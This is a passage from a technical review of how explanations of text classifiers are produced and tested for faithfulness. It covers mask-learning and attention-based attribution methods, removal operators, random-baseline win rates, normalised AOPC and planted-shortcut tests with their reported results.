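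This target assumes that the classifier favours no class when every token is masked. Berman and colleagues found this was false for their classifier, which averages the final vectors of all tokens, including masked ones. They had to apply the mask a second time, just before averaging. Classifiers that predict from a single summary token did not need this step.

They tested the method on DNA. The classifier reads sequences of about 250 tokens, each standing for six DNA letters, and predicts the organism's superkingdom (such as bacteria or viruses), phylum and genus. The figures are accuracies averaged over classes.

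| Input | Superkingdom | Genus |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 71.67% |
| With the mask | 98.39% | 69.88% |
| Mask values rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 40.86% |
| Highlighted stretches, classified separately | 69.98% | 36.32% |
| With the inverted mask | 46.70% | 5.71% |

The mask appears to preserve almost everything, but the tokens above 0.5 are much less sufficient on their own. The classifier evidently still used tokens with values such as 0.3, which a rounded display would show as irrelevant. Berman and colleagues also cut out the highlighted stretches and classified them without gaps, but these did no better, so the gaps that rounding leaves in the sequence probably don't explain the difference. A good score for a soft mask therefore does not show that the highlighted words are enough. The masks were also not especially sparse, with 67% of values above 0.5.

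#### Learning from other explanations

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, train an explainer without any soft mask. For text, the procedure is:

1. Explain each training text with eight existing methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion.
2. Discard near-duplicates among the explanations.
3. Score the rest on ten faithfulness metrics and discard any that falls below a threshold on one of them.
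4. Train the explainer to imitate the explanations that remain.
5. Gradually shift the training towards a correlation loss, which rewards scores whose sum over a set of words predicts how far the output falls when those words are removed.

The last step needs only the classifier's outputs on altered texts. The gradient passes through the explainer's scores, not the deletion, so no word has to be partly deleted.

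Guo and colleagues prove that scores which are optimal for every collection of word sets would be optimal on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that such scores exist, but they may not when evidence is redundant. The classifier f = 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × x₃ from the discussion of SHAP is an example. Removing word 3 lowers f by 0.3 and removing word 2 does nothing, so word 3 must score higher than word 2. But removing words 1 and 2 lowers f by 0.7, while removing words 1 and 3 lowers it by only 0.3, so word 2 must score higher than word 3. No scores satisfy both conditions, so the theorem gives no general guarantee, and the trained explainer is better seen as a compromise among metrics.

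Much of the performance comes from imitation. For a transformer on IMDB, the average deletion score (lower is better) was 0.189 with both losses, 0.192 with the imitation loss alone and 0.708 with the correlation loss alone. The quality of the imitated methods therefore matters, but Guo and colleagues ran LIME with only ten altered copies per text instead of its usual 5,000. They also used the same ten metrics to filter the training explanations and to evaluate the final ones. A flaw shared by these metrics, such as a reliance on broken texts, would affect both the training and the evaluation.

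DeepFaith's explainer takes only the text as input, not the classifier or its prediction, so updating the classifier doesn't change the highlights until someone retrains the explainer. This design makes the explainer very fast but poorly suited to investigating an unexpected label, because the classifier has probably departed from its usual pattern in that case.

#### Costs compared

These times come from different hardware and texts, so only the large differences are meaningful.

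| Method | Cost before the first explanation | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | none | 2–3 minutes |
| Attributive Masking Learning | training on about 1,000 texts | 0.01 seconds |
| The same with fine-tuning | as above | about 1.5 seconds |
| Explainer of Berman and colleagues | 15 hours 40 minutes | about 0.01 seconds |
| DeepFaith, on AG News | eight methods and ten metrics on the training texts, then training | about 0.001 seconds or less |

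LIME took 26 seconds per DNA sequence for each level of classification. At one level, training Berman and colleagues' explainer takes as long as about 2,200 LIME explanations, so it saves time for a moderation system that labels thousands of comments a day but not for an auditor with fifty disputed cases. Barkan and colleagues report that the beam search described earlier took about 35 minutes per IMDB review, even with a width of 10.

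### Amplifying words instead of hiding them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, propose a method for generative models that leaves every word in place and changes how much attention it gets. Attention Bias Optimization adds a number α_j, the bias of token j, to the attention logits, the values that the softmax turns into attention weights:

logit_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + α_j

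Each token has one bias, which applies in all heads and layers. A bias of 1 multiplies the token's share by about 2.7 before the softmax rescales the shares to sum to 1, so a weight of 0.10 becomes 0.23 if the other biases are zero. The method then solves

minimise −log p(target) + λ Σ_j sigmoid(α_j)

The target is the output to be explained, which for a prompted classifier would be a label word such as "positive". The penalty discourages high biases on tokens that do not help. The final biases are the attribution. Zhang and colleagues also tried separate biases for each head and layer, but these made the optimisation unstable without improving the results.

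#### Is the attribution causal?

Zhang and colleagues call their scores "causal by construction". The method intervenes on the model, so a high score is evidence that increasing the model's attention to a token would raise the output. But a faithful explanation has to identify the tokens that produced the output at the attention they actually received, before any intervention.

Their examples show the difference. They hid three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", in a long text and asked for the password. The model answered "Yin", the first. As they increased the bias on the sentence containing "Vin", the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it became the model's answer. In another example, a maths problem states that 25% of the "remaining" students take jazz. The model failed to account for "remaining" and answered 55%, but with extra attention on that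 word it gave the correct answer, 60%. The word could change the output because the model had not taken it into account before. Across 50 problems that the model had misread, boosting hand-picked words corrected 45. This is good evidence that attention can steer the model, but it concerns answers that the model had not given on its own.

When the target is the model's own answer, a word that the model barely used may likewise get a high score because more attention to it would strengthen the answer. A word that the model relied on may also get a low score. Suppose the score for "positive" rises with the attention on "gorgeous" but levels off at a weight of 0.2, and the word already gets 0.5. Deleting the word would substantially lower the score for "positive", but more attention to the word would not raise that score. Biases in the deeper layers are also hard to assign to words, because by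 then the network has mixed the tokens. In tests with long prompts, the method put more than half of its total score on text that was irrelevant by design, although it did better than the methods it was compared with.

#### Why the results vary between runs

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that optimising each example separately adds variance across runs and examples, which makes the results less stable in some contexts. They attribute this variance to an uneven landscape of possible solutions, in which different starting points can lead to different answers. The biases start at random values, and they report averages over three runs, without error bars.

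The objective may add to the problem. Subtracting the same amount from every bias lowers the penalty but leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If every token of the prompt has a bias, as the definition implies, lowering all the biases together always improves the objective, so there is no best solution. The scores then depend partly on where the optimisation starts and when it stops. It runs for 50 to 200 steps at a typical learning rate of 0.01, so a bias can move by only about 2 from its random starting value. When using the method on a single text, it is safer to run it several times and trust only the words that consistently rank highly.

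### Learning which attention heads to read

AT2, short for "Attribution with Attention", also works with attention but leaves it unchanged. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that some heads attend to relevant words and others do not, so a plain average mixes the two. They learn one coefficient θ for each head:

s_i = Σ_h θ_h × (attention of head h to token i)

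The sum includes the heads of all layers. Suppose one head gives "gorgeous" 0.6 and "film" 0.1, and another gives "gorgeous" 0.1 and "film" 0.7. A plain average gives "film" the higher score, 0.40 compared with 0.35 for "gorgeous". With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two heads, "gorgeous" scores 0.55 and "film" 0.16.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from deletion experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, they make 32 altered versions, in which each token has a 50% chance of being deleted. They delete tokens by blocking attention to them in all layers, then record the probability of the original output. They fit the coefficients to maximise the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the (transformed) probabilities. This requires about 64,000 forward passes, once per model. Each new explanation then takes less than half the time of one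 forward pass, because running the model already produces the attention weights.

This puts AT2 in both families. Its scores come straight from the trained network, as in a visualisation-based method, but an optimisation decides how to combine them. Unlike MaRC, it solves no problem for the text at hand, so the user knows only that these heads predicted the effects of deletion well on other texts. That knowledge appears to transfer, since coefficients learned on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned on the task itself. In the tests, which covered summaries and question answering, AT2 roughly matched linear models fitted separately to each text with many deletions. (*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applies mask learning to a model's internal components instead of its words.)

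Like raw attention, AT2 gives the same scores whichever one-token label we ask about, so it cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against it.

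## Why can an explanation pass one test and fail another?

Researchers remove words from texts to test explanations, to find them and to train explainers. Each time, they assume that the resulting change in the classifier's output shows what it relied on in the full text. But the change also depends on how they remove the words and on quirks of the classifier, so the same explanation can do well on one test and badly on another.

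### Lost evidence or damaged text?

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) describes a film-review classifier that rated the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with a probability of 0.99. Integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" as most important, and replacing all three with an "unknown" token lowered the probability to 0.72. Replacing "The" as well raised it to 0.86, and then replacing "and" raised it to 0.95. Deleting the words instead gave a similar result, with a probability of 0.95 when only "words" was left.

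The classifier was probably responding to an out-of-distribution input, rather than treating "The" and "and" as evidence against a positive label. Its training data contained no reviews consisting of five unknown tokens and one noun, but it still had to output a probability.

Hase and colleagues think the usual objection, that we cannot tell lost evidence from damaged text, needs sharpening. They argue that with a single trained classifier, the changed words must have caused the fall, because nothing else changed. The difficulty is in interpreting it. People expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned to treat as evidence, but the classifier's reaction to a kind of text it never saw in training depends heavily on other things, such as the random starting values of its weights.

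Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. If we explain its predictions by replacing the word with a mask token, every score depends on the positive probability the model gives to the mask token by itself. Nothing in the training data determined that probability. Suppose the model rates "gorgeous" positive with probability 0.95. If it gives the mask token 0.90, the word appears to contribute 0.05. If a model trained from another random start gives the mask token 0.30, the same word appears to contribute 0.65.

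There is some evidence of this in practice. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers with the same architecture and similar accuracy, but different starting weights, got very different faithfulness scores.

### Which removal operator does the least damage?

Hase and colleagues compared five removal operators:

- Attention masking leaves the removed tokens in place but stops the other tokens from attending to them.
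- Mask-token replacement puts BERT's mask token in each gap.
- Deletion closes the gaps, which makes the text shorter.
- Zeroing replaces each removed token's embedding with zeros.
- Marginalising fills the gaps with words that a language model considers likely, and combines the predictions over many fillings.

Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from ten random starts each, then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the fall in accuracy. They removed the same tokens with every removal method, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the method. Accuracy fell least with attention masking and mask tokens. For BERT on SST-2, zeroing reduced accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than mask tokens did. For RoBERTa on the same dataset, deletion reduced it by up to 4.7 points more than attention masking did.

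Marginalising was regularly more than ten points worse than the best operator, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. This is possibly because fluent replacements can add new evidence. If the model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", the text looks ordinary but now supports the opposite label. Accuracy is therefore only a rough measure of how unusual a text looks to the classifier.

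### Training the classifier on damaged text

Hase and colleagues' main remedy, which they call counterfactual training, is to include damaged texts in the classifier's training data. Every training text appears twice with the same label, once in full and once with only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Fragments such as "a film but" will appear with positive and negative labels about equally often, so the classifier should learn to give both labels similar probabilities for them.

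Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost disappeared. The faithfulness scores also changed, and the table shows some of them in percentage points for SNLI (the sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage).

| Measure | Method | Ordinary classifier | After counterfactual training |
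|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, SNLI (lower is better) | Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 |
| | Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| | LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Comprehensiveness, BoolQ (higher is better) | Local search | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| | LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| | Anchors | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Hase and colleagues explain that good scores are easier to reach on an ordinary classifier, because a search can find odd fragments that push its confidence close to 0 or 1. The ranking of methods can also depend on the classifier. On SNLI, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for the ordinary classifier but worse for the retrained one.

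*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach with RoBERTa. Fine-tuning on partly masked texts did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no longer out of distribution for the fine-tuned models.

Both remedies require control over how the classifier is trained. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead takes an existing classifier, fine-tunes a copy on inputs with up to 10% of their elements removed at random, and runs the faithfulness test on the copy. The test removes a random half of the rationale, but never more than 10% of the text, and averages the results over 50 draws. In a text of 100 tokens, a 10-token rationale loses 5 tokens, and a 40-token rationale loses 10 instead of 20 because of the cap.

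The same cap applies when the test removes tokens from outside the rationale. At least 90% of the text therefore stays visible, which keeps the removals within the range used to fine-tune the copy. But this also means F-Fidelity cannot test whether a rationale is enough on its own, which the original sufficiency measure is meant to do.

To check their method, F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took reasonable explanations and replaced a growing share of them with noise, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20. A good test should rank the less noisy versions higher. They measured this with a rank correlation, where −1 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a completely reversed one. For one image classifier and explanation method, a plain deletion test scored 0.81, meaning it mostly ranked the noisier explanations higher, while F-Fidelity scored −0.60.

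On text, however, the plain test did almost as well as F-Fidelity. With a recurrent network, both were essentially perfect on SST-2 and BoolQ. With a transformer on SST-2, the plain test averaged −0.93 over the different rationale sizes, compared with −1.00 for F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues think this is because text classifiers tolerate missing words better than image classifiers tolerate missing pixels. Blanking 10% of the input lowered the image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 42%, but on SST-2 it lowered the recurrent network's from 82% to 80% and the transformer's from 81% to 73%. They recommend the plain test for classifiers that tolerate missing input well.

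An explanation that is 40% noise is probably much worse than one that is 20% noise, so even a crude test, such as ordinary deletion, could rank them correctly. Choosing between LIME and integrated gradients is harder, because their errors are of different kinds and the test's removal operator may favour one of them.

### Comparing a rationale with random words

Basu and Chakraborty leave the classifier unchanged and compare every rationale with 50 equally large sets of random words from the same text. They reason that if any deletion damages the text, a rationale should at least do better than random sets.

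Their method, ICE, first measures how much of the prediction survives when only the rationale remains:

normalised score retention = [s(rationale kept) − s(blank)] / [s(full text) − s(blank)]

Here, s is the score of the predicted label, and "blank" is the prompt without any text. A retention of 1 means the rationale preserves the prediction completely, and 0 means it does no better than an empty prompt. The win rate is the share of random sets with lower retention than the rationale.

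ICE does this with two operators. One deletes the words outside the rationale. The other, called retrieval infill, replaces them with random tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding those on a list of words that give away the label. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate the difference with the text "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which has a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for a blank text. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive".

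| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% (46 of 50) | 68% (34 of 50) |

The rationale is the same in both columns, but the evidence for it is much weaker in the second. Basu and Chakraborty call the first result "faithful" and the second "weakly faithful", although 68% meets their own 60% cut-off for "faithful".

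A win rate for one short text is also crude. Five words make only ten pairs, so the 50 random sets contain many repeats. About one in ten of these sets is the rationale itself, which ties under deletion, and ties count as losses, so a win rate of 92% is about as high as we could expect here. ICE's formula for the p-value (one plus the number of random sets that do at least as well, divided by 51) gives 0.10 for deletion and 0.33 for replacement. ICE becomes informative when it averages over many texts.

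#### How often do explanations lose to random words?

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News, using 500 texts per dataset. They explained each prediction with attention and with gradients, which gives 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, so the explanation did worse than random words on average. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. The lowest win rate, 29.5% for gradients with GPT-2 on e-SNLI, is clearly worse than chance, but nine of the 18 were between 45 and 50%. Some of these nine may be no worse than random, because ties lower the win rate slightly and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other combinations extend roughly two to six points either way. ICE also measures only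 what happens when the rationale is kept, so a gradient explanation that fails here could still pick out words whose removal would change the prediction.

A raw score would have missed even the clear failures. In a further experiment, on steps of written reasoning instead of words, Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness, counted as positive above 0.5, with win rates, counted as positive above 55%. The two measures gave different results in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those only the raw score was positive. For one model on SST-2, raw comprehensiveness was 0.86 even though the chosen steps beat only 20% of random selections, because removing almost any steps would have lowered the model's score.

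#### How much does the operator matter?

The largest gap between the operators was 44 points. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. Gradients had 83.7% and 83.4% for the same model and dataset. Someone who used only deletion would slightly prefer attention to gradients, even though attention did worse than random under replacement.

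This case is an exception. Changing the operator changed the win rate by less than three points in half of the 28 comparisons for attention, and by more than 12 points in only three. It moved five of the 28 across the 55% threshold, above which Basu and Chakraborty see positive evidence of faithfulness. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts and lower ones on long reviews.

The operators that suited BERT in Hase and colleagues' study do not suit every model. BERT learned to handle mask tokens during pretraining, but GPT-2 did not. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words with unknown or padding tokens for GPT-2 on SST-2, the win rate of attention was about 13%, compared with 60% under deletion. Damage to the input alone should not produce such a low win rate, because the random sets go through the same operator. If the replacement tokens leave the output hardly dependent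 on the remaining words, many comparisons may end in ties, which count as losses. Basu and Chakraborty describe the outputs as degenerate and do not use masking for generative models.

Replacing words can also produce unnatural text. The replacement words are ordinary individually, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more like a film review than "gorgeous seductive" is. Some replacement words may also carry evidence. The list of excluded words for AG News contained no topic words, so they could be drawn as replacements, although Basu and Chakraborty estimate that a random draw would rarely include them.

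The instruction in the prompt can matter as much as the operator. With GPT-2 on SST-2, replacing the standard instruction with a minimal one lowered attention's win rate from 73% to 43%. A win rate therefore depends on the model, prompt, dataset and operator as well as the explanation method.

The earlier finding of no detectable correlation with human rationales comes from three models on e-SNLI. For each model, the correlation between win rates and overlap with the rationales was below 0.04 in absolute value. The samples were too small to rule out a weak correlation (below about 0.14), but a strong one would have shown up.

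### Comparing explanations of different classifiers

The same explanation method can get very different scores on two classifiers that are about equally accurate. Crothers and colleagues replaced words with unknown tokens, in the order given by integrated gradients, until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share of words replaced, and a text whose label never changes scores zero. Here are their results for Wikipedia comments that the classifiers label as toxic or non-toxic.

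| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (macro F1) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Texts whose label never changed | 9% | 86% |

Integrated gradients do not necessarily explain BERT much better than RoBERTa. About 91% of the comments are not toxic, and replacing words in a harmless comment should not make it toxic. RoBERTa's unchanged label is therefore arguably correct, yet it counts against the explanation.

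If we leave out the texts whose label never changed, the order reverses. The remaining 14% of RoBERTa's texts must have an average fidelity of 11.8 / 0.14, or about 84%, so their label changed after only 16% of the words. The same calculation for BERT gives 67% of the words. The headline score therefore depends much more on how each classifier treats a text full of unknown tokens than on the explanations.

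Crothers and colleagues also point out that masking resembles an adversarial attack, a small change to a text that makes the classifier get it wrong. One news classifier labelled a story about a Venezuelan recall vote "world news". Replacing "vote" with either "election" or an unknown token changed the label to "business". A high fidelity score can therefore indicate a fragile classifier. Crothers and colleagues recommend against using masking scores to compare classifiers, but accept them for comparing explanations of the same classifier.

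Edin and colleagues show that the problem would remain even without damaged text. Consider two classifiers that simply add up their inputs:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With all inputs equal to 1, both classifiers give a score of 1, and each classifier's weights explain it perfectly. Removing inputs one at a time, from the largest weight to the smallest, lowers f₁ by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which is 0.75 on average. For f₂ the average is 0.90. The explanation of f₂ looks more faithful only because f₂ relies mostly on one input.

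Their normalised AOPC corrects for this with the lowest and highest scores possible for that classifier and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both perfect explanations now have a comprehensiveness of 1. For real texts, a beam search like Zhou and Shah's finds approximate limits. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. A raw score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

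Edin and colleagues ranked classifiers and explanation methods before and after the correction. The table shows how well the two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Dataset | Classifiers, comprehensiveness | Classifiers, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
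| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The correction mostly preserves the ranking of methods for a given classifier, but it often changes the ranking of classifiers. Someone choosing only between LIME and attention for one classifier can therefore probably skip it. This saves time, since finding the limits took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. AG News required a beam 200 times wider than the other datasets.

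Normalisation corrects the scale of the scores but not what they measure. The limits it uses also come from masked texts, so they are affected by the classifier's arbitrary reactions to masking.

Hase and colleagues' study is one of eleven in leading venues that Edin and colleagues found to compare AOPC scores across classifiers. With counterfactual training, local search's score on BoolQ falls from 72.8 to 47.8. Local search comes close to the best possible score, at least on short texts, so the fall probably reflects a lower best possible score more than worse explanations. Hase and colleagues similarly warn that it would be a mistake to prefer ordinary classifiers because they seem easier to explain.

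### Can we test the tests?

To find out which of the many possible tests work, Chan and colleagues compared six by diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a test rates a real explanation above random scores. These are the averages for BERT over three datasets.

| Test | Diagnosticity | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise as more important words return?) | 73.3% | 87 |
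| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Correlation between scores and single deletions | 66.9% | 87 |
| Does removing the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 1 |

The last test does badly because removing a single word rarely changes the label, so the real and the random explanation usually get the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the best average results and need little computation.

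Their argument depends on real explanations nearly always being more faithful than random ones. Basu and Chakraborty's results cast doubt on this, at least for gradients on generative models. If some real explanations were worse than random, a perfect test would rate the random scores higher in those cases, which would lower its diagnosticity. Diagnosticity can identify a useless test, but a three-point difference between two tests probably means little.

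Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, avoid deletion. They make small changes to a text, such as swapping in similar words or altering characters, until the classifier changes its label. Since the classifier must have treated the two texts differently, they argue, a faithful method should give different explanations. They measure the difference as

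d = 1 − (τ + 1) / 2

where τ is a rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The value is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. These are results for BERT on SST-2, with similar words swapped in.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Difference after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.66 |

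LIME and SHAP do well on both tests, but the ranking of gradients and gradient times input reverses from one test to the other. Manna and Sett take this as a reason to distrust deletion tests. They present passing their own test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so the test is meant to reject bad methods.

We doubt that it is even a necessary condition. In the recall vote example, the classifier's decision depended on the same position in the text before and after the attack. A method that measures only the size of each word's effect could correctly highlight "vote" in the first text and "election" in the second, yet it would score poorly on the test because the two rankings would be nearly the same. A signed method would probably score well even if the classifier relied on the same words throughout. When there are only two labels, evidence for one is evidence against the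 other, so a signed ranking tends to reverse when the label changes. This may explain much of the gap between gradients and gradient times input. Random scores would also average about 0.5 and so easily beat gradients.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) also compares faithfulness metrics. Basu and Chakraborty cite it for the finding that no single metric works across all tasks, which fits the other results.

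### Change the classifier or leave it alone?

Researchers have responded to the out-of-distribution problem in two ways. Hase and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues adapt the model to damaged text. Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and report results for several operators. They argue that F-Fidelity tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood damaged inputs, while an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful to the model in use.

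Fine-tuning a copy of a classifier on texts with missing words rewards it for using several clues instead of one, so the copy may rely on different words from the original even if it is equally accurate. Zheng and colleagues found, for an image classifier, that fine-tuning with more of the input removed made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original. This is a fair objection to testing a copy, but it does not apply to counterfactual training before deployment, because the classifier under test is then the one people use.

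Testing the model unchanged does not fully answer the question about the model in use either, because users send it whole texts, not a random fifth of the words. Hase and colleagues' argument still applies, since the model's output on such fragments depends partly on random factors in training. Random baselines cancel out the damage that all fragments share, but "gorgeous seductive" and "a movie" may differ from the model's training data in different ways. Agreement between two operators is better evidence than a result from one, though both could be wrong in the same direction.

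A team that is still training its classifier should include partly masked texts in the training data, because this reduces accuracy little or not at all and makes later tests more meaningful. For an existing classifier, it seems best to report deletion and replacement results with random baselines, and to treat any gap between the two as uncertainty about the explanation. These tests took Basu and Chakraborty about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one graphics card, while they estimated that fine-tuning a copy would take several hours. Removing a tenth of the words at random beforehand is also a useful check. If accuracy barely falls, ordinary deletion tests are probably good enough to separate a decent explanation from a bad one, as Zheng and colleagues found on SST-2.

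## What do tests with a known answer show?

In removal tests, we infer what a classifier relied on from its reaction to damaged text. We can instead arrange the data so that we know the answer beforehand. Suppose we insert the made-up word "zorp" into a few thousand reviews and label them all positive, regardless of their content. A classifier trained on these reviews will learn that "zorp" means positive, so an explanation of its prediction for a new review containing "zorp" should rank that word first. Sarpong and Commey point out that human rationales cannot supply such an answer.

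### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a protocol. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but would probably fail elsewhere. Real classifiers learn such rules. For example, some sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The protocol has six steps:

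1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. Take random texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions and set the labels accordingly. Add these texts to the training set, and make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and check that they do about equally well on ordinary texts.
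4. Check that on the shortcut test set, the model trained on mixed data gets almost everything right and the other gets only half right.
5. Rank the tokens of each test text with every explanation method.
6. Measure how often the shortcut tokens come out on top.

Step 4 provides the known answer. If a model without the shortcut does no better than chance, the other words don't help predict the label, so a model with near-perfect accuracy must be using the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues used BERT and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), and both scored at least 99.7% on every shortcut test set.

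If a planted token marks a review as positive and the review is positive anyway, the model may rely on the rest of the text as well as the token, so the known answer may be incomplete. Bastings and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In "token in context", that token counts only if another special token is also present. In "ordered pair", two tokens both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. The score is precision, the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. A method that always finds only one token of a pair therefore scores 0.5. These are the results on SST-2, where ranking tokens at random gives a precision of 0.10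 or less.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
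| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm is almost perfect for BERT but usually finds only one token of a pair for the LSTM. Gradient times input does well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. The gradient norm's success on BERT is surprising because it could not rank the words at all in the linear classifier discussed earlier. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers add their output to their input, but they did not test this. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences may mean little.

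### The settings matter as much as the method

The two gradient rows in the table use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each token's list of numbers into one score. One takes the mean, which lets positive and negative entries cancel out, and the other takes the norm, which prevents this. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) used the mean and found planted single tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute the poor result to this choice.

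The precision of integrated gradients depends heavily on the baseline. With BERT and the ordered pair on SST-2, precision was 0.31 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with mask tokens and 0.14 with padding tokens. Precision also depends on whether the method explains the raw class score or the probability. With the mask baseline and a single token, switching to the probability lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.48. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 rarely helped.

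LIME's precision depends on how many altered copies of the input it uses and how it removes words. For a single token in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, going from 100 to 3,000 copies raised its precision for BERT from 0.67 to 1.00. For the token in context on SST-2, replacing words with the "unknown" token gave a precision of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for deleting them and 0.62 for replacing them with mask tokens. Bastings and colleagues think the unknown token worked better than the mask token because BERT had seen it during fine-tuning but had not seen the mask token. If so, out-of-distribution inputs can distort explanations as well as the tests used to evaluate them.

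These choices also affect explanations of ordinary texts. For one film review, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain names to a label could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

### More realistic plants

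Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a less extreme shortcut than an artificial token that always goes with one label. They planted actors' names in about 0.3% of the training reviews for a GPT-2 classifier. Replacing the original name in a positive review with that of an actor linked to negative reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. They then checked how well each method's scores separated this name from random names in the same reviews. LIME and a new method, Head-based Token Attribution, both did better than integrated gradients. The new method selects the attention heads whose output favours one label, then multiplies each token's attention weight by the evidence for the label that the head takes from that token. It needs one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

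Because the test is realistic, its known answer is less certain. The classifier labelled over half of the positive reviews correctly despite the planted name, so it is unclear how much the name mattered in any one review. Comparing names only with other names also doesn't show whether a method would rank the planted name above words like "dull" or "gorgeous".

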